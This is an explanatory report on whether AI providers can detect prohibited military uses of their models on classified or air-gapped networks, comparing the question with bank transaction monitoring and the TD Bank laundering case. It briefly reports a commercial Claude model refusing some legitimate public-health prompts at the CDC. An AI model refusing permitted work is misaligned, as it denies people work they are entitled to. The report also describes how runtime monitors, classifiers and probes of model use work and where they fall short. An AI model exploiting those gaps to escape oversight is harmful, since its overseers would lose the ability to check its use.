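# Can AI Model Providers Detect Prohibited Uses in Classified or Air-Gapped Deployments?

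## What providers forbid and where classified models run

Companies that train large AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply them to armed forces and intelligence agencies as well as to the public. Some of these companies forbid certain uses, chiefly mass surveillance of a country's own people and weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. But much of the government's work with the models happens on secret networks closed to outsiders, including, for most purposes, the companies themselves. Whether a company could find out that a customer had broken its rules depends on what the rules cover and on whose machines the model runs.

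### Rules on use

A provider is the company that trains and supplies a model. Providers limit their customers through a usage policy, which Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* defines as a developer's policy on how people can and cannot use its model. The policy becomes binding when the developer writes it into its terms of service or the model's license.

Some of these rules concern content, such as malware, scams and harassment. Others concern end use, meaning the purpose the model's output finally serves, as distinct from the user's request. Klyman gives the example of AI21 Labs, a developer that barred customers from automatically posting its model's text on any public site where more than 100 people might read it. The same text could comply with that rule or break it, depending on how the customer posts it. The prohibitions that matter most for military customers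 also concern end use.

A prohibited use is an end use that the provider's contract or usage policy forbids, whether or not the law also forbids it. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the US government can lawfully buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine such scattered data into a picture of anyone's life. A customer could do this within the law, as Amodei reads it, and still breach Anthropic's terms.

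Anthropic has two "red lines" for military work: mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a "social credit" system.

Military customers can use models for many purposes outside the red lines. Klyman warned that developers might negotiate private contracts looser than their public policies, and Anthropic did so openly. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy for Anthropic's Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anyone checking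 for prohibited surveillance would have to distinguish it from a large volume of permitted intelligence work.

### Classified networks and air gaps

A classified network is a government network cleared for secret information and closed to the public internet. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, rebranded the Department of War by executive order in 2025) grades its cloud systems by "Impact Level". Level 5 is the highest grade for sensitive unclassified data (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, DefenseScoop, 2026). Level 6 is for secret data, and Level 7 is a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

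An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside, so data crosses only by a controlled transfer, such as on an inspected disk. The term overlaps with "classified" but does not mean the same thing. A classified network can join thousands of computers in many places, and contractors with security clearances may work on it, but it has no open route to the public internet. In both cases, usage records stay inside, out of reach of a provider's ordinary staff, unless the government releases them.

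### Where the model runs

A trained model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. It runs on whatever computers hold a copy, and those computers don't need a connection to the company that trained it. Deployments differ in how isolated the model is from its provider.

The deployment closest to the provider is its own commercial service. The provider operates the service, and customers reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Government employees use it too, at least privately. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes a US official who pays for Claude, Anthropic's model, and uses it at home. The official says 20 minutes of work with Claude would take four hours on government systems.

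The next step is a government cloud region, a group of data centers that a cloud company keeps apart for government customers and runs under government security rules. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, uses a government cloud. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and on August 31, 2026 the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and of Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. All three are cleared for Level 5. Cloud regions can also be classified. In May, Oracle (2026) announced an agreement to put its AI products on the Pentagon's classified cloud networks, and OpenAI describes its own classified deployment as "cloud-only".

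A model can also run on a contractor's platform, as one component of a product that soldiers or analysts use. The main example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon for intelligence and targeting work. Claude ran inside Palantir's Maven tools on classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent and other reporters that by September 2026 all the Maven work had moved to other models, and that its users had tried ChatGPT and Grok. The rules also pass through a third party, since it was the Pentagon's platform partners who agreed to Anthropic's usage policy.

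A provider can also deliver a copy of the model and leave the customer to run it on its own servers. Anthropic's supply of Claude Gov, its line of models for national security users, comes close to this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic's role in deployment was limited to giving the model to the Pentagon or to a main defense contractor. After that, Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" the model. It also could not send a patch, as a software company would, because changing a Claude model means training a replacement. The case also mixed forms of deployment, since Claude Gov reached its users through partner platforms, and outside cloud companies joined the Pentagon in testing each new version.

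An edge device is a machine in the field, such as a drone, that carries its own computer and can keep working with no connection. The New York Times reported in August 2026 on fully autonomous drones guided by machine-learning software on Nvidia chips, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. These drones are edge devices, but The Intercept does not say who made their software, and it may not be a language model. OpenAI says it does not supply models for edge devices under its Pentagon agreement.

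The form of deployment most distant from the provider is an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run. The provider may never learn who has a copy. Nvidia and Reflection, an Nvidia-backed startup, both work on open models and were among the companies the Pentagon approved for its classified networks in May 2026. Breaking Defense reported that Michael called open-source models "a new effort here at the department". Licenses for open models often restrict use, but Klyman noted in 2024 that nobody had tested whether one common family of these licenses could be legally enforced, and that few people were paid to try.

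A deployment's classification level alone doesn't determine how well the provider can observe it. A model on an unclassified drone may be harder to observe than one in a top-secret cloud region where the provider's own cleared engineers work.

### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes of AI tools. That fall it told Anthropic that joining GenAI.mil would mean dropping every usage restriction. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended this demand to all the Pentagon's contracts for AI services, ordering officials to add "any lawful use" language within 180 days.

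Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its two red lines, and on February 26 Amodei publicly refused to drop them. On February 27, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. OpenAI reached an agreement the same day. Its contract allows "all lawful purposes", though OpenAI says the contract also protects the three red lines. The parties added language on domestic surveillance on March 2.

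Google and xAI also made follow-up deals. By May 1, the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* listed eight companies: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The terms of the agreements are mostly secret. Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails".

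Two courts have since reached opposite rulings. On August 27, the federal district court in Northern California permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to reconsider that ruling. Anthropic asked it to do so on October 13, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

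### Forbidding, preventing and detecting

Public debate tends to conflate whether a provider may forbid a use, whether it can prevent that use, and whether it can detect it, though answering one of these questions does very little to answer the others.

Whether a provider may forbid a use is a question of law, contract and bargaining power. Most of the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about this question. Hegseth argued that a supplier should not have a veto over the military. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, agreed that operational decisions belong to the military but argued that Anthropic's two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. Even if Anthropic had won outright and got both exceptions into a signed contract, it would have been no better able to see what the Pentagon did with Claude.

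A provider can prevent prohibited uses by training a model to refuse them, by running a classifier (a program that scores a request or response for how likely it is to belong to a given category) and blocking what scores too high, or by cutting off the service. These measures can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that a commercial version of Claude refused some of its legitimate public-health prompts. The government now wants providers to have less of this power over national security systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, or materially modify it, without the government's knowledge and approval. On its face, this requirement covers interference but not a monitor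 that only watches (software or staff that examine a model's use for signs of a prohibited use).

Prevention can also work without detection. OpenAI argues that its models cannot power a fully autonomous weapon because such a weapon would need a model on the device itself, and OpenAI supplies none for devices. If the premise holds, the safeguard works even if nobody at OpenAI reads a prompt. Detection can also come too late to stop a breach, as when an auditor finds one in last month's records.

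Anthropic and OpenAI have given very different accounts of their ability to detect prohibited uses by the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work as "a purely contractual limit", which the company cannot enforce by technical means, and found that Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses its model. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. OpenAI said in February that its setup would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", using classifiers that it runs and updates, with cleared staff in the loop.

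OpenAI made that statement the day after signing, so it describes a plan rather than results. The contract amendment that The Intercept obtained has a "System Oversight" section, but the government blacked out all of it. Whether the plan works matters because OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government breaks the terms, and it can only do that if it finds out about the breach.

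## How banks monitor transactions and what they find

Banks face a similar problem. A $9,000 transfer looks much the same whether it pays for a used car or a shipment of fentanyl, and a customer buying fentanyl won't tell the bank. US law has nonetheless required banks to report on their customers' payments for more than fifty years. Government auditors, a bank trade group and one very large criminal case have provided fairly detailed evidence of how well this reporting works.

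Transaction monitoring is the review of payments by a bank's software and staff to find crime. Banks mainly look for money laundering, in which criminals pass their proceeds through accounts or businesses until the money looks legitimate.

### From the new customer to the investigator

The oldest part of the system requires banks to report cash transactions by size, without judging the customer. In 1972 the Treasury used the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 to require a report on every cash transaction above $10,000, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The Treasury has never raised the threshold, which would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if adjusted for inflation. Some customers tried to avoid the reports by structuring, which means breaking a sum into smaller transactions to stay below the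 threshold. In 1987 the Treasury told banks to add up related cash transactions over each business day.

Suspicious activity reports came later and do require judgment. A bank files one to tell the government confidentially about a transaction it thinks may involve a crime. Congress authorized these reports in 1992, and banks began filing them on a standard federal form in 1996.

The process starts when someone opens an account. Rules under the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 that took effect in 2003 require banks to verify the customer's identity. Since 2018, banks have also had to find out who owns or controls a company that opens an account.

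The government has recently cut back on ownership checks. In March 2025, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the Bank Secrecy Act, exempted about 99% of the companies that had to report their owners directly to the government, according to GAO. On November 19, 2026, FinCEN proposed that banks no longer repeat their own ownership check whenever an existing business customer opens another account. *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times* (Gayed, 2026) reports FinCEN's estimate that companies and other legal entities open about 5.46 million accounts a year.

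Next, the bank must understand the purpose of the account and build a risk profile, so that it knows what to expect from the customer. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) against TD Bank describes this duty and the rest of the reporting rules, which define suspicion partly by comparison with the profile. A transaction is suspicious if the bank has reason to suspect that it involves criminal proceeds or aims to evade reporting, or if it is unusual for the customer and the bank can find no reasonable explanation. For example, nightly cash deposits would be normal for a restaurant, but the bank would need an explanation if a retired teacher made them.

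Software then checks transactions against rules, which banks call scenarios. If one or more transactions meet a scenario's parameters, the software raises an alert, as the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts* in the TD Bank case explains. One of TD's roughly 40 scenarios flagged personal accounts with more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers over five days. Other banks' systems also compare customers' current behavior with their past behavior, and newer ones use statistical models that learn patterns from data. TD's replacement system includes machine learning, BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported. Branch employees can also raise concerns, sometimes about things that payment records don't contain, such as a customer's refusal to show identification.

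A common way to set alert thresholds is to investigate cases that fell just below a threshold as if they had raised alerts, and count how many deserved a report. If enough did, the bank lowers the threshold. This gives the bank some idea of what it misses, but only among cases that nearly raised an alert. A scheme that resembles none of the bank's monitoring scenarios won't appear in the sample.

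An analyst reviews each alert and either closes it or refers it for further investigation. If the activity still looks suspicious and totals at least $5,000, the bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR), generally within 30 days of detecting the facts behind it. The bank doesn't have to prove a crime to file, and it must not tell the customer about the report. In September 2026 regulators clarified that a bank may discuss possible fraud with a customer as long as it doesn't reveal that a report exists, according to Law360's *Banks Can Discuss Fraud Without Disclosing SARs*.

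The reports go into a FinCEN database that 464 law enforcement, regulatory and national security agencies can search. Users ran 2.52 million searches through FinCEN's own tool in fiscal year 2025, and federal agencies with integrated access ran another 61 million, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Teams of investigators meet in 94 federal court districts to read the reports and hand out leads (IRS, 2026).

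Information also flows back to the banks. Under the PATRIOT Act, investigators can ask financial institutions through FinCEN whether they hold accounts for named suspects. In fiscal 2025 they asked about 6,883 people and organizations and got 64,259 positive responses. Banks can also share suspicions with each other, and more than 7,200 institutions have registered to do so. Sharing matters because a launderer can use several banks, each of which sees only its own part of the scheme.

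On April 7, 2026, FinCEN proposed a larger reform that would judge banks' programs by how well they combat crime rather than by technical compliance. If a bank had set up its program properly, regulators could bring certain actions only for what FinCEN (2026) calls "the most serious deficiencies" in running it. The law firm Orrick, in *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026), expects the basic structure of these programs to survive. The reform was still a proposal in late October, and Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

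### How many alerts lead anywhere

The best-known figures on false alerts come from *Getting to Effectiveness*, the Bank Policy Institute's 2018 survey of 19 large and midsize banks. The institute is the banks' trade group and wants lighter rules, but nobody else had collected numbers like these. In 2017 the 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports. That is one report for every 25 alerts, so on a simple reading about 96% of alerts did not lead to a report.

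The true share could be somewhat different because several alerts can lead to one report, and some reports start with a bank employee rather than with software. Analysts close an alert when they don't find enough to report, which doesn't prove the customer innocent.

Even good software can produce mostly false alerts when the base rate, meaning the share of all activity that is criminal, is low. Suppose that 1 transaction in 10,000 is criminal, and that a monitor catches 90% of the criminal ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million transactions, it would flag 90 criminal ones and 9,999 innocent ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be right. These numbers are invented, but any monitor looking for something rare among many ordinary transactions has the same problem.

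Investigators follow up on few of the reports. Among surveyed banks that kept track, the median bank received law enforcement inquiries about 4% of its suspicious activity reports, by its own account. For cash reports, the average was 0.44%. If the 4% rate held overall, around one alert in 600 would have led to an inquiry. Even among customers whom banks had marked as high-risk, a median of only about 6% were the subject of a report, and 0.3% the subject of a follow-up inquiry.

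An investigator can read a report in FinCEN's database without calling the bank, so the 4% does not measure the share of reports that anyone uses.

 

GAO has measured use of the database directly, though only for cash reports. Institutions filed 167 million of these reports from 2014 through 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them in FinCEN's system during those years.

Institutions filed 4.3 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2022 and 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, on top of 21.5 million cash reports. The Bank Policy Institute (2024) estimated, based on 15 large banks, that each suspicious activity report takes 21.41 hours of work. Banks also have a reason to file when in doubt. Speaking for the banking industry in 2018, Baer made this point by asking senators to imagine police officers who were most likely to lose their jobs for failing to write a ticket or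 file a report on time (*Testimony of Greg Baer*).

Of the investigations that criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened in fiscal 2025, 11.7% began with a Bank Secrecy Act filing, but 88.6% had a main subject with at least one filing in the database. Investigators evidently use the filings much more often to learn about someone they already suspect than to find a new suspect.

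Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, uses the smaller percentage to argue against the whole system. Anthony, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, estimated the number of IRS investigations in 2025 from earlier years and concluded that about 275 had started with a report, compared with 28.7 million reports filed. The 275 figure seems to cover only cases that began with a suspicious activity report, and counting every kind of filing gives about 308. A bigger weakness is that he compares reports available to hundreds of agencies with the investigations of only one, the IRS. FinCEN doesn't say how many FBI investigations began with a report, so outsiders can't calculate the percentage properly.

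### The money recovered

Financial institutions spend $59 billion a year on compliance, according to an estimate cited by Anthony, and the sums recovered are small by comparison. The investigative teams that review suspicious activity reports seized assets worth $385.4 million over fiscal 2023 to 2025, according to the IRS. Over the same period, IRS cases that used Bank Secrecy Act filings led to more than $450 million in forfeitures and nearly $500 million in restitution to victims. These totals may overlap, and some of the cases would have succeeded without the filings.

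None of this gives the share of criminal money that the system recovers. Calculating that share requires knowing how much money criminals launder undetected.

FinCEN does report a recovery rate for one program, which tries to stop stolen money before it disappears abroad. Victims and investigators reported $362.6 million to the program in fiscal 2025. Its partners froze half of that and returned $95.5 million, or about 26%, to victims. But fraud victims usually notice that their money is gone and complain, while money laundering and secret surveillance often have no victim who would notice.

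### What reports do besides opening cases

Defenders of the system reply that counting new cases leaves out most of the reports' value. In fiscal 2025, the FBI linked 38.8% of its active investigations of complex financial crime and 15.1% of its international terrorism investigations to suspicious activity or cash reports. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) surveyed personnel at six federal law enforcement agencies, and more than 72% said they had used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. These users found the reports useful most often for identifying new subjects.

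Some of the evidence for this reply is weaker than it looks. FinCEN says that 91% of surveyed users find the data valuable, but it surveyed people who already use its search tool, and it warns that low response rates may limit the results. The IRS points to a 98% conviction rate in cases involving the filings, but its investigators win more than 90% of their federal cases overall.

The reports also show patterns that no single case would reveal. According to Orrick (2026), FinCEN analyzed 67,540 reports on suspected human smuggling from 2023 through 2025, covering nearly $4.9 billion. Filings fell 62% from 2024 to 2025, while illegal crossings of the southwest border also declined sharply. The reports as a whole therefore seem to have followed a real change, even if many were useless individually.

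Anthony answers that investigators who already have a suspect could get a warrant for that person's bank records. This is a strong argument about privacy, but it implies that the records are useful, and it depends on the bank having kept them. The banking figures suggest that an AI provider's usage logs may be more useful for checking a specific allegation than for discovering a breach that nobody has alleged.

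### TD Bank

All these figures depend on the bank monitoring its transactions, which TD Bank mostly failed to do for years. TD, the American arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank, was the tenth-largest bank in the United States. In October 2024 it became the first US bank to plead guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). The bank and its parent agreed to pay about $1.8 billion to settle the criminal case, and regulators' fines brought the total to more than $3 billion.

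TD had a qualified compliance officer, written policies and monitoring software, and the Department of Justice accepted that parts of its compliance program "appeared adequate on paper". But TD had excluded domestic electronic transfers between banks, most checks, transfers between its own accounts and many other transaction types from monitoring. From January 2018 to April 2024, it failed to monitor 92% of its transactions by number and 74% by value, a total of 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion.

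TD did not keep its scenarios up to date for the transactions it did monitor. Between 2014 and late 2022, the bank added no scenarios and removed at least nine. Executives wanted spending to stay level from year to year, a policy the bank internally called the "flat cost paradigm", and most of the changes they did approve reduced the number of alerts that staff had to review. Even so, more than 70,000 alerts were waiting for review in 2018. From 2018 through 2022, the bank tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 scenarios.

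TD's handling of Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, shows that a bank can monitor payments and still catch almost nothing. In August 2020, TD added Zelle payments to two scenarios designed for wire transfers and kept their thresholds of $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers over five days. But TD capped personal Zelle activity at $10,000 over thirty days, so hardly any customer could have set off an alert. In July 2021, TD executives told their regulator that the bank was conducting "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle, which was true only in the sense that the scenarios covered Zelle payments.

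Three laundering networks took advantage of this and moved more than $670 million through the bank. Da Ying Sze, who ran the largest, moved about $474 million between 2018 and 2021. He brought in cash, sometimes more than $1 million in a day, and deposited it in other people's accounts. Branch employees could see what was happening. When one asked how the transactions were not money laundering, a colleague replied, "oh it 100% is." Sze also gave branch employees more than $57,000 in gift cards.

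Some employees warned the compliance department, which was short of staff and told branches to stop sending warnings about certain customers, including David's network. TD filed suspicious activity reports on the network, but they covered only about 70% of the suspicious activity and didn't mention David. He was also missing from 564 cash reports covering $413 million, because staff named the account holders instead of the person making the transactions.

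A second network, which claimed to trade in jewelry and gold, deposited more than $122 million in cash in one account without setting off any automated alerts. TD had switched off its scenario for large business cash deposits in 2011, intending to recalibrate it, and hadn't switched it back on. The Department of Justice calculated that the scenario would have raised about 161 alerts on that account. TD filed no report on the network until investigators contacted the bank.

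In the third scheme, launderers put money into American accounts and withdrew it from cash machines in Colombia, with help from five TD employees. The bank's analysts did find this pattern, tracing it through 74 accounts in 2019, and they recommended looking for corrupt employees. Executives received the analysis but made none of the recommended changes over the next eighteen months, partly because they worried about the effect on customers. Withdrawals in Colombia rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021. The bank identified the corrupt employees only after police arrested one of them in October 2023.

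TD took nearly four months on average to close an account after deciding to do so. Customers moved another $5.16 billion through these accounts between 2018 and 2021.

The case also contains some of the better evidence that monitoring deters crime, or at least moves it elsewhere. David tried many banks and settled on TD because it had by far the most permissive procedures. TD managers acknowledged in 2019 that other banks' safeguards were driving the Colombian networks toward TD. This effect would not show up in statistics on reports and investigations, because a bank has nothing to report when a launderer gives up on using it.

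TD spent $507 million on fixing its US anti-money-laundering program in its 2025 fiscal year and expected to spend a similar amount in 2026, according to American Banker's *TD has completed 'majority' of US AML remediation*.

### Correspondent banking

TD could have monitored its customers and didn't. In correspondent banking, a bank carries payments for people who aren't its customers at all.

Suppose a furniture maker in Ghana needs to pay a supplier in Ohio in dollars. Her bank in Accra has no direct access to the American payment system, so it keeps a dollar account at a large bank in New York. The Accra bank sends an instruction, and the New York bank takes the money from that account and forwards it to the supplier's bank. Because its customer is the Accra bank, the New York bank has never checked the furniture maker's identity and has no profile of her business to compare the payment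 against. It sees the names and the amount in the payment message, and perhaps a few words about the purpose. If the Accra bank is sending the payment for a smaller bank, there are two banks between the New York bank and the person paying.

The New York bank mostly has to rely on the Accra bank's checks. American rules require it to investigate the Accra bank's business and its controls against money laundering, but not to identify each of that bank's customers. It can also screen names against sanctions lists, look for unusual patterns in the payments and ask the Accra bank questions. If the answers are poor, it can close the account, but that also cuts off the Accra bank's honest customers who rely on it.

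Reports from American banks can still help expose foreign networks. FinCEN used them to identify about $9 billion in potential Iranian "shadow banking" flows during 2024, according to Compliance Week's *FinCEN flags $9 billion in Iranian shadow-banking activity*. FinCEN drew on many banks' reports and published its analysis after the money had moved. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that in November 2026 FinCEN dropped a six-year-old plan to make institutions collect and pass on identifying information for smaller cross-border payments.

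An AI provider whose model runs inside a contractor's product is in a similar position to the New York bank. The provider's customer is the contractor, and the analysts who type the requests are the contractor's customers.

### Conditions the system relies on

Even its modest results depend on arrangements that Congress, regulators and banks built up over decades:

- The bank has a complete record of the payments it handles, because making a payment means recording it. TD still had records of the transactions it failed to monitor, so FinCEN could require a review of past transactions to find the reports that TD should have filed.
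- The bank knows who its customer is and roughly what the account is for. Correspondent banking weakens this condition, and David got around it by using other people's accounts.
- Payments and reports follow common formats, so software can sort and compare them. TD's software lacked the codes it needed to monitor 98% of domestic electronic transfers between banks.
- Reports go to an independent recipient. FinCEN is neither the bank nor the customer under suspicion, whereas in classified AI work the customer is the government itself.
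- The law protects the bank when it reports. Since 1992 it has shielded banks from customers' lawsuits over suspicious activity reports, and FinCEN has run a program for individual whistleblowers since 2021.
- Banks face penalties for not looking. Monitoring costs money and can drive away profitable customers, so the penalties have to be large. TD paid $37.5 million in 2013 over its failure to report a Ponzi scheme in time, and then let its monitoring go out of date for most of the next decade.
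- Banks need to learn which of their reports helped. This is the condition that the American system meets least well. Law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful the reports are, so FinCEN can't tell the banks, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022). The IRS started a program in March 2025 to give banks more feedback. Without it, a bank adjusting its thresholds has to rely largely on its own analysts' opinions of which alerts deserved a report.

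## What a provider can see in each kind of deployment

An AI provider gets a record of a request only if the request passes through computers the provider controls, or if whoever runs the computers agrees to share the record. In much military work, neither condition is met.

### What the records show

Running a model can produce several kinds of record. A prompt is the text that a user or the user's software sends to the model, and an output is the text the model returns. Logs show when each request arrived and from which account, and they often include the prompt and output. A monitor adds alerts or risk scores. Billing records show how much text an account has sent and received, usually measured in tokens, the short pieces of words that models read and write.

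A provider can read what users asked for if it has their prompts, but the bill alone shows little more than how much an account was used. For example, if an agency had a model summarize the phone and travel records of a million people, at 2,000 tokens per person, the bill would show 2 billion tokens. Translating a captured archive of foreign documents could produce the same total.

What a provider can see also depends on who can change the model and its filters. If the provider controls the filters, it can add a new one when it learns of a new kind of misuse, but a customer with that control can switch off any that raise alerts.

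### Commercial services and other companies' clouds

On its own commercial service, a provider receives the prompts, produces the outputs, runs the filters and bills the customer. It can also replace the model at any time. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. A provider may choose to promise business customers that it won't keep their prompts.

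Many customers reach a model through a cloud company instead. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers Claude and models from other companies through its Bedrock service. The customer sends prompts to AWS, which runs the model on its own machines. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS keeps each provider's models in a dedicated account that the provider can't access. AWS looks for abuse with its own software and bills the customer. The provider presumably learns how much its models earn, but it doesn't see what people do with them.

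This separation is a business arrangement, and AWS and Anthropic changed it in June 2026 for two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers who wanted to use them had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. Anthropic would keep the data for 30 days, and people could review it. The data had stayed inside AWS with every earlier Claude model on Bedrock. The June version of AWS's *Data retention* page described the sharing as a requirement "for access to certain models".

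AWS has since reversed most of this. The current version of AWS's *Data retention* page lists sharing with providers as a legacy option, and AWS's own staff now do any human review. According to the European Sovereign Cloud version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS does not share retained prompts and outputs with the companies that made the models. Until the end of 2026, some large customers can have AWS retain nothing. After that, AWS will keep all their traffic for up to 30 days so software can check it for abuse.

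Within a few months, Anthropic went from seeing no prompts on Bedrock to seeing all those sent to its newest models, and then lost that access. The models ran on AWS's machines throughout. A provider with enough bargaining power can evidently get a cloud company to hand over its customers' prompts. But the Bedrock rules apply to commercial customers, and access would be harder in a classified region, because the prompts could not be sent to Anthropic's ordinary offices and cleared staff would have to read them inside the region.

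### Claude Gov

Claude Gov is the best-documented military deployment because Anthropic and the government fought over it in court. In its August 2026 order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Claude Gov has a "limited monitoring safeguard", which records a risk score for prompts. The safeguard cannot intervene or affect the model's behavior, and Anthropic cannot access the scores. Anthropic also cannot view the Pentagon's prompts and has no "direct visibility" into how the Pentagon uses the model.

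If an analyst used Claude Gov to compile files on American protesters, the safeguard might give those prompts high scores, but Anthropic would never see them. The court did not say which harms the safeguard is meant to detect, or whether anyone in the government reads the scores. A monitor designed to detect questions about nerve agents could easily give a low score to a request to match names with addresses.

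The court relied mainly on evidence from Anthropic. Thiyagu Ramasamy, an Anthropic executive, wrote in a sworn declaration that the company has no back door or remote "kill switch", and that any update would need approval from the government and its cloud provider. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April with the federal appeals court in Washington, adds that after deployment the company "cannot operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems". A probe is a small program that checks a model's internal calculations, instead of its text, for signs of misuse.

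Anthropic had a motive to play down its access, since it was fighting a designation based on the fear that it might sabotage military systems. But the Pentagon controls those systems and had just as strong a motive to prove Anthropic wrong. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, argued in a declaration that Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery, and he mentioned cleared Anthropic engineers. Anthropic replied that only the Pentagon could give such engineers access and that they would work under its oversight. By August, the government had backed away from the claim of backdoor access, and the California court called Anthropic's evidence "unrebutted". In September, the appeals court in Washington accepted that Anthropic's influence over its models was a security risk, but a company can influence a model during training without knowing how the customer uses it.

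Anthropic learns a little from the tests that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies run on each new version. It doesn't perform or supervise these tests, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback, which may show what the customer wants the model to do better. Anthropic also learns from complaints. It worked with its partners and the government to fix the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention once it knew about them. Customers have reason to complain when a model refuses a legitimate request, but not when it helps with a prohibited one.

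When Claude runs inside a contractor's platform, the contractor may know far more than Anthropic about the end use. The contractor's software can write part of the prompt, add material from a database and send the output to another program. Palantir could therefore know that an output had gone into a list of targets, even if the prompt only asked for a summary. Scientific American raised the possibility that Claude was identifying people of interest inside Palantir's systems, and that nobody at Anthropic could say where the analysis ended and the targeting began. Anthropic would have to ask the contractor how the output was used.

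### Reports that Anthropic could see classified use

Early press reports, however, suggested that Anthropic could see classified usage. In January 2026, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and reporters later learned that the military had used Claude in the operation. In Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid*, an unnamed source said that Anthropic could see both classified and unclassified usage and was confident that all of it followed the company's policy. A source quoted in Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) also said the company was confident that the military had complied in every case.

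The court record contradicts the source's claim of visibility. The source may have meant what Anthropic heard from its partners, since Fox News also mentioned the partners' own compliance work, or the source may have been wrong. Anthropic's interests changed along with the account. In February it wanted to reassure the public, and in March and April it wanted to show the courts that it had no control. The later account deserves more weight because Anthropic gave it under oath and the government did not rebut it.

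Another report from February fits the later account better. The Wall Street Journal reported that after the raid an Anthropic employee asked a counterpart at Palantir how the military had used Claude, according to Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*. If Anthropic could already see classified usage, its employee would have had less reason to ask, although that employee might not have had access. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon. It said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that it had not discussed them with industry partners either, apart from "routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

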